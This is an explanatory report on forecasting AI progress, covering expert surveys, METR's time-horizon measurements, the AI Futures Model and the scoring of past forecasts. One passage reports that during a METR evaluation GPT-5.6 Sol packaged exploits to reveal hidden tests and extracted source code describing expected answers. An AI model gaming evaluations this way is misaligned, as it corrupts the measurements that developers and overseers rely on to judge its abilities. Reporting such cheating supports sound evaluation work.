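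A sentence such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" greatly overstates what the answers support. It also leaves out the early end of the published HLMI forecast, which gave a 10% chance by 2027. The surveys are good at measuring the range of informed opinion and how it changes. Even if the question wording adds twenty years to the forecast in every wave, the difference between waves is unaffected. AI Impacts itself considers the forecasts rough estimates and doubts that they are highly reliable. It argues that they are still worth collecting because governments will base decisions on some guess about the future anyway, and the guesses of thousands of researchers are often better than those of whoever happens to be present.

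### A panel that returns every month

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, while the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly for its LEAP panel, which began in June 2025 and is due to run through 2028. The institute chose them for their standing. At launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute compares their answers with those of 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, reweighting the public's answers to match the US population. Each month participants answer questions on a theme such as robotics or jobs and explain their reasoning. Most of the questions will have a checkable answer. The first three waves produced 1.7 million words of explanation.

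The written reasons are useful because forecasters with opposite views can give similar numbers. In the wave of November and December 2025, for example, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for most questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes some panellists who attributed the high valuations and the data-centre boom to a bubble, and others who expected AI agents to generate enormous revenue without much hiring. Those two groups will react very differently to the next year's news.

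In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The public's figure was 10%. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

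The median AGI date of 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives this century, comes from the April and May 2026 wave. Another question in that wave helps explain why the date is so late. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The typical expert therefore seems to expect around twenty years between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work. That gap accounts for most of the difference between LEAP's timeline and the AI companies'.

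Because the Forecasting Research Institute uses the same panel, it can see who has changed their mind. In mid-2025 it asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Nine months later, among panellists who answered both times, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes were small, although AI companies thought a great deal had happened in those nine months. About three-quarters of these panellists stayed within a point of their first answer.

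The institute found almost no difference between groups of experts. It compared the groups in pairs on each suitable question from the first three waves, and 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant, when about 20 would be expected by chance. This is surprising because Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a divide when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading AI companies.

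The two results can both be right. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading companies, so most of the industry group worked elsewhere. Field and colleagues asked about AI that speeds up its own development, and laboratory staff may have seen evidence of this that outsiders haven't. Their 25 interviews are enough to show that a divide exists, but too few to measure its size.

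### A vote share mistaken for a probability

A mistake in LEAP's first report changed the meaning of one of its best-known results. The institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer. According to the published summary, the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

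The institute asked panellists what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. This wording makes sense because no statistical office will ever announce which scenario came true, and a later vote can at least settle the question. But the answers are predicted vote shares, not probabilities that each scenario will happen. If someone expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, her chance of winning could be 70% or 90%.

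A panellist might see a 30% chance of a clearly rapid world, in which 90% of the panel would vote "rapid", and otherwise expect 5% to do so. The average share she expects is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5%, close to the 30% chance she gives a rapid world. But if she answers with the share she thinks most likely, she will say 5%. A second panellist might be sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 30% will vote "rapid". He would answer 30% even though he sees almost no chance of a world that most people would call rapid.

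Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected the report. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Because panellists will choose the "closest match", they could pick the rapid scenario even if there are no new cancer cures. The 2026 AGI question also depends on a future vote of the panel, but it is about the probability that more than half will agree, so its 80% is a probability.

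### Reports from professional bodies

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research in March 2025. Under Francesca Rossi, then AAAI president, about two dozen researchers wrote chapters on 17 topics, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey. About two-thirds of respondents were academics and about a fifth worked in corporate research. The most quoted result is that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

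The respondents gave no date for AGI, though their answer is often cited as evidence that it is far away. Someone can believe that present methods will fall short and also that researchers will find better ones by 2029. The panel's purpose was to advise the field on what to study, and asking which methods look inadequate suits that purpose. A forecast needs a dated event, a probability and some way to settle the result. The question's wording would make the result hard to settle, because companies have since trained models to reason at length and to work in teams, and people could argue indefinitely over whether that counts as scaling up the approaches of early 2025.

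In a small poll from October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI whether current methods were enough to reach AGI and when they expected it. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports the results. Of the respondents, 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Yet 22.3% believed that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% expected it in three to five years. These last three groups make up 66% of respondents, so at least 18% must have said both that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough and that it already exists or will arrive within five years.

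A poll of 103 volunteers is a poor guide to the whole field, and its definition of AGI (roughly, a well-trained person's level across a wide range of intellectual tasks) is easier to meet than LEAP's. Still, it shows that some researchers doubt current methods yet expect AGI early.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a newer document of a similar kind, backed by governments rather than a professional society. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It reports that experts disagree about whether AI will greatly accelerate AI research and that the evidence is mixed. A text that so many people must accept tends to reach this kind of conclusion. The report is more useful for learning which questions are open than for finding a predicted date.

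### The case for slower progress

AI researchers got a bad reputation by promising too much, and funding collapsed in the periods known as AI winters. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, recalls that the field afterwards learned to prefer rigorous results today to predictions about tomorrow. That habit is a reason to discount some of academics' scepticism, because they may avoid bold forecasts to protect their reputations. The essay adds that it has become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon.

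The better arguments don't depend on naming such a task. One is that companies train and test AI on work with clear goals and quick feedback, but much valuable work has neither. In February the international report noted that AI agents beat people at two-hour research engineering tasks but did worse than them at eight-hour ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a later Anthropic result that its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at 40-hour tasks.

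The same passage of the international report also points out that real researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and that it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has helped. This point has held up better, and it fits well with OpenAI's own figures, in which high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output.

The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. If AI makes 70% of the work ten times faster, and the other 30%, such as waiting for large experiments to finish, takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original time, so it goes 2.7 times faster. Even if the 70% became instantaneous, the job would go only 3.3 times faster. But the 30% may not stay fixed, because AI might find smaller experiments that answer the same questions, and companies keep buying more computers to run them on.

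In a 2025 pilot study that the international report describes, forecasters thought it unlikely that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters raised theirs to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms people at month-long research projects. Anthropic's Jack Clark, by contrast, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, which is well short of the threefold speed-up the forecasters considered but should still raise the lower estimates.

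There is also evidence that AI progress is smoother than some forecasts of sudden change imply. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 of experienced workers' evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They found little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow sets of tasks. The standard for success was only "minimally sufficient" quality, and many employers want better. Still, progress is fast enough that, if the trend continues, AI will meet that standard on most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

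The argument from adoption is the strongest, I think, of the slower-progress camp's claims about the economy.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI could transform the economy as thoroughly as electricity did and still take decades to do so. A hospital or a bank can't use a capable model until it has worked out who is liable for mistakes, reorganised its staff and satisfied its regulators, and a better model doesn't speed up any of these steps. Where errors are dangerous, people also learn what is safe by trying things in the real world, which takes time.

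This argument concerns what happens after AGI arrives, so it can be right even if AGI arrives in 2028, and it gives little reason to expect AGI to come late. AI companies don't need a regulator's approval to use their own models for research, and they start doing so before anyone else can buy them.

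## Trends in measured AI performance and models built on them

Forecasters can rely less on opinion by measuring what AI systems do, plotting the results against release dates and extending the line. Most benchmarks are poorly suited to this, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. AI systems soon score near the top of a new test (the test is then "saturated"), and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. The benchmarks that would challenge the systems of 2035 don't exist yet, so nobody can forecast scores on them.

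METR's time horizon measures every task by how long it takes a skilled person. Because this works for tasks that take two seconds and tasks that take two weeks, a single trend line can cover models from GPT-2 in 2019, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to the agents of 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates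 or times from its own quality checks.

Kwa and colleagues (2025) took the original tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* from three sets and put them on one scale. The shortest are 66 single steps of a developer's work, each taking 1 to 30 seconds. The longest include research engineering problems designed so that most experts can make progress in eight hours.

METR then connects the AI to software tools, tests this setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the AI six times on each task in the main set. Most scoring is automatic, but reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.

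Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $k$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t = h$, the probability is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, at the shorter task length where the probability is 80%.

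Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which makes $k$ about 0.6. The curve then gives it a 74% chance at a two-hour task and a 30% chance at a 48-hour one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took these figures from METR's data file in October 2026:

| AI system and release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
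| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

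Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so which model is ahead depends on how much reliability the user needs. The uncertainty intervals are also wide enough that the order could be due to chance.

A 12-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people 12 hours. People often misread it as the time the AI spends working, or as an even chance at every 12-hour task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

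### One starting point, three growth rates

In its first results, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised the test, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time for the whole series stayed at about 196 days, but that figure relies on old scores for the earliest systems, which METR hadn't retested. For systems released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (95% interval 107 to 161). For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

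The AI systems had not changed, but on the new mix of tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 came out 35% and 57% lower and that of GPT-5 came out 55% higher, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The 131-day doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks were used.

The choice of starting year makes an even larger difference. Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, and extend it two years at each rate:

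| Systems included in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 | About 160 hours, or 4 working weeks |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.6 | About 570 hours, or 14 working weeks |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 8.2 | About 3,500 hours, or nearly 2 working years |

The longest and shortest of these forecasts differ by a factor of 22, although all three come from one organisation's published data. Uncertainty about the starting value matters less. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, which is 3.5 doublings, or about 15 months at one doubling every 131 days.

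Statistics alone can't determine which period to fit a trend to. A long window has more data but includes years when companies trained AI differently. A short window is closer to current practice, but it has few points (METR's revised series contains only 11 systems that set a record) and can mistake a temporary burst for a lasting rate. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, argues that recent growth was such a burst. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this can raise the share to 50% without buying more chips, but another fiftyfold increase would exceed its total computing power. The essay therefore expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's last update to the series, in May 2026, showed no slowdown yet, with a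 doubling time of about 129 days in the fit since 2023.

### What extending the line assumes

Every row of the table assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, in line with the trend since 2010, it will increase by a factor of about 3,000 in five years. Better chips cover part of that increase, but the rest requires more spending, which customers have so far funded. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. This growth makes a sudden halt to investment less likely in the next year or two. Revenue can't keep growing this fast for long, because a few more years at such rates would take it past the size of whole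 economies.

Growth that will level off can't be distinguished from growth that won't until it starts to slow. METR rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no slowing, and because small changes in the data lead to very different ceilings when such a trend is fitted to the early part of the curve. This is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out.

The measure also has to keep its meaning when applied to real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times start without background knowledge. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, and says that an experienced employee who knew the project would often be faster. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other people or agents, that resources are rarely limited and mistakes rarely have consequences, and that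 METR timed a very small and unrepresentative sample of people. He concludes that the benchmark is close to useless for judging whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

How much an error in METR's human task times affects a forecast depends on the kind of error. If METR overestimated every time by the same factor, the trend line would be too high but its slope would be right. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error is plausible because METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the other 26.

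Using data from inside AI companies, Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark trends imply the same success rate on tasks 41 times longer at Google and 33 times longer at OpenAI. He also finds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those trends predict.

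OpenAI's data are less discouraging at lower reliability. In its November update on research acceleration, OpenAI reported that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to those four numbers gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. With two points per curve, these estimates are imprecise, but they suggest how both sides could be right, since the agents were quickly getting better at long tasks while still failing at a fair number of short ones. A forecast of when companies can leave AI unsupervised should probably use the slower 80% trend.

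The third requirement is a supply of tasks that AI still fails. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. When an AI passes nearly every task, the fitted curve reaches 50% success at task lengths for which there is almost no data. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

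Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the system packaging exploits into its submissions to reveal hidden tests, and extracting source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It inferred from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the system was not far ahead of its rivals. METR was thus relying partly on the trend to interpret a measurement that should have informed the trend.

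A company can also raise its scores, without cheating, by training models on tasks that resemble the test. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests this may have inflated Anthropic's internal scores for Mythos Preview. Outsiders would find this hard to rule out, because ordinary improvement raises the same scores.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new capability measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

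### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For METR's November report on Anthropic, its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal data on training, computing power, staffing and spending on AI agents, and interviewing about 15 people. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it free access to their systems.

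METR's central estimate was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The 1.9 estimate given earlier comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR's wider range allows for other evidence and for doubts about the index.

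Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) raises some of those doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. An index also has no natural unit. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a month, which is twice the progress only if a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale.

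METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up from AI alone is about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. At the ends of METR's range, the same share would give 1.24 or 2.6.

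The 80% figure has the weakest support of any number in the assessment. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This can be consistent with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

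METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted parts of the roughly 100-page report. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public evidence provides fairly good support for the finding that progress sped up, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about the cause and the absence of bottlenecks.

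### How the AI Futures Model turns trends into dates

Before 2025, the best-known forecasting models extrapolated trends in computing power because they had no long-running measure of AI ability. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. She used biological comparisons, such as the computation a brain performs while growing up and the total performed by evolution. She then projected when somebody could afford that much computation. Her median date was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 two years later. Her estimates of the required computation spanned many orders of magnitude, and there was little anyone could measure in the meantime to narrow them.

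The AI Futures Model still expresses its target as an amount of computation, but it uses recent measurements to set that amount. Its main quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. A discovery that halves the computing power needed for a given result counts the same as doubling the computing power used. In a hypothetical example, if computing power grew fourfold in a year and efficiency grew threefold, effective compute would grow twelvefold.

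The first milestone is the "automated coder", reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute this requires, and the model simulates how quickly companies reach that amount. As AI systems improve, they speed up the research that improves them, so the simulated growth can accelerate. Repeating the simulation with many sets of assumptions gives a distribution of dates.

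Choosing the required level, known as anchoring the model, is hard. The original version used METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this serviceable but admit to "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without its engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling will take less time than the one before. If doublings always take four months, nine of them take three years. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, nine take about two years, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but a mild acceleration would have been hard to detect.

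The second way to anchor the model is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the forecaster extrapolates the excess over 1. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an excess that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$ doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

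This is easy to follow, but the starting uplift is very uncertain. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's internal survey in April gave a figure of 4. If Kokotajlo's other two estimates stay the same, a starting uplift of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and one of 4 moves it to September 2027.

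Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times faster, which is one natural reading of Anthropic's survey result. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and how it framed its questions. Kokotajlo replies that the trend can be informative even if the level is wrong. Anthropic's answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and unless employees had also become much more prone to exaggerate, the real uplift must have grown quickly. This is a fair point about direction, but employees who hear every month that AI is transforming their company might well become more prone to exaggerate.

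The third anchor is revenue. Sales are a somewhat less artificial measure than a benchmark because customers pay for work that AI actually does. Todd argues that competition from free models makes prices more likely to fall below the value of the work than to exceed it. But sales can also rise because a company finds new customers for abilities its AI already had.

All three anchors gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. Each author then chose weights for the three and made an all-things-considered forecast for the automated coder, on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

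| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The simple uplift calculation gives May 2028 with Kokotajlo's own numbers, but his median is six months earlier. The three men share a model and most of their evidence, yet Lifland's 90% date is forty years after Kokotajlo's. The model makes their assumptions explicit, but their forecasts also depend heavily on how much each of them trusts it.

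In November, the group kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times, to match METR's report. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027, earlier than the simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group settled on some point in 2027. It had good reason not to adopt February, because even the fastest of its August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, so the filter kept a small and unusual set of simulations. If the model was wrong in some way that no setting could fix, those simulations had matched METR's report by luck.

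### Later, then earlier

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2028 when the group published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and by that November it was about 2030. The AI Futures Model, released around the turn of the year, also gave later dates than the group's previous model. The main reason was that the authors had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. During 2026 the medians moved back:

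| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row understates the final move, because a superhuman AI researcher is the harder milestone. Lifland's previous median for it was about 2030.

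A forecaster should change her forecast when the evidence changes, so the number of revisions doesn't show whether she forecasts well, but their pattern can. If she expects to forecast an earlier date next month, she should move her forecast now. Her revisions should therefore be unpredictable, with no tendency to continue or reverse. A long run in one direction suggests she is reacting too slowly to evidence, and repeated reversals suggest she is reacting too much to noise. The three moves earlier in 2026 look like slow reactions and the reversal after 2025 looks like overreaction, but with so few revisions, chance could explain either.

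In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April move partly to new AI systems that had stayed on the fast trend since 2024, an ordinary update on new evidence. They had also switched to METR's revised tasks, which made growth look faster without any change in the AI systems. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his four-month doubling time, which is roughly a third of his move.

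The forecasters had mistakenly lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research, and they corrected it in the November revision after METR reported a large speed-up. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have made much of this update months earlier, when the companies were describing the same speed-up, and he worries that some are now updating too far. Whether Lifland's three-year shift was too large depends largely on how often METR would report "about twice as fast" if AI were contributing little.

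Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a fast world, where such a report has a 50% chance of appearing. If the report would appear 5% of the time in a slow world, the fast world becomes 71% likely. If it would appear 20% of the time, the fast world becomes 38% likely. The second, more cautious calculation still nearly doubles the original probability, and it seems closer to what an outsider can justify, because METR's own range extends down to 1.3 and the evidence that might settle the matter is mostly secret. The authors, who also had other evidence, published within a week of the report and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

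Ten days later, METR released its results on open-ended tasks. Its staff had asked AI systems to design new evaluations and, Newsroom America reports, found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation takes research taste, the AI Futures Project's term for the ability to choose which ideas are worth pursuing. A superhuman AI researcher would need a great deal of it. One of the project's simple extrapolations assumes that research taste will keep improving at its recent rate, and gives a date of July or September 2027.

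## How the forecasts did when they came due

Between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to talk each other round. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran this Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, could score 38 of the questions by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

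| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and superforecasters both underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech says superintelligent AI is in sight. The average expert disagrees*. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which scores on MATH and other benchmarks were in the far upper tail of what AI experts and superforecasters had predicted.

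The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from optimism about technology rather than from knowing more.

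Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute points out that the questions suited these rules, since many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

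### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the coming year in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most of them were early in a career in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with what happened:

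| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
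| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with one large miss on Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because they might draw scrutiny.

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect largely because of timing, as respondents predicted the year ahead well only after seeing a jump in scores. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score AI had already reached by the end of 2024. Two-thirds of the 413 people on the final leaderboard answered after the announcement,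 according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The revenue forecasts were wrong for a simpler reason. Many respondents assumed that sales would double or triple, when they actually grew 4.8-fold. The starting figure in the question was out of date, but tripling even the correct one, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.49. Their average is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to conclude much from, and OpenAI decides these ratings itself.

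The 2026 edition of the survey stopped taking forecasts on 25 January. It covers the whole calendar year, so nobody can score it fully before January 2027.

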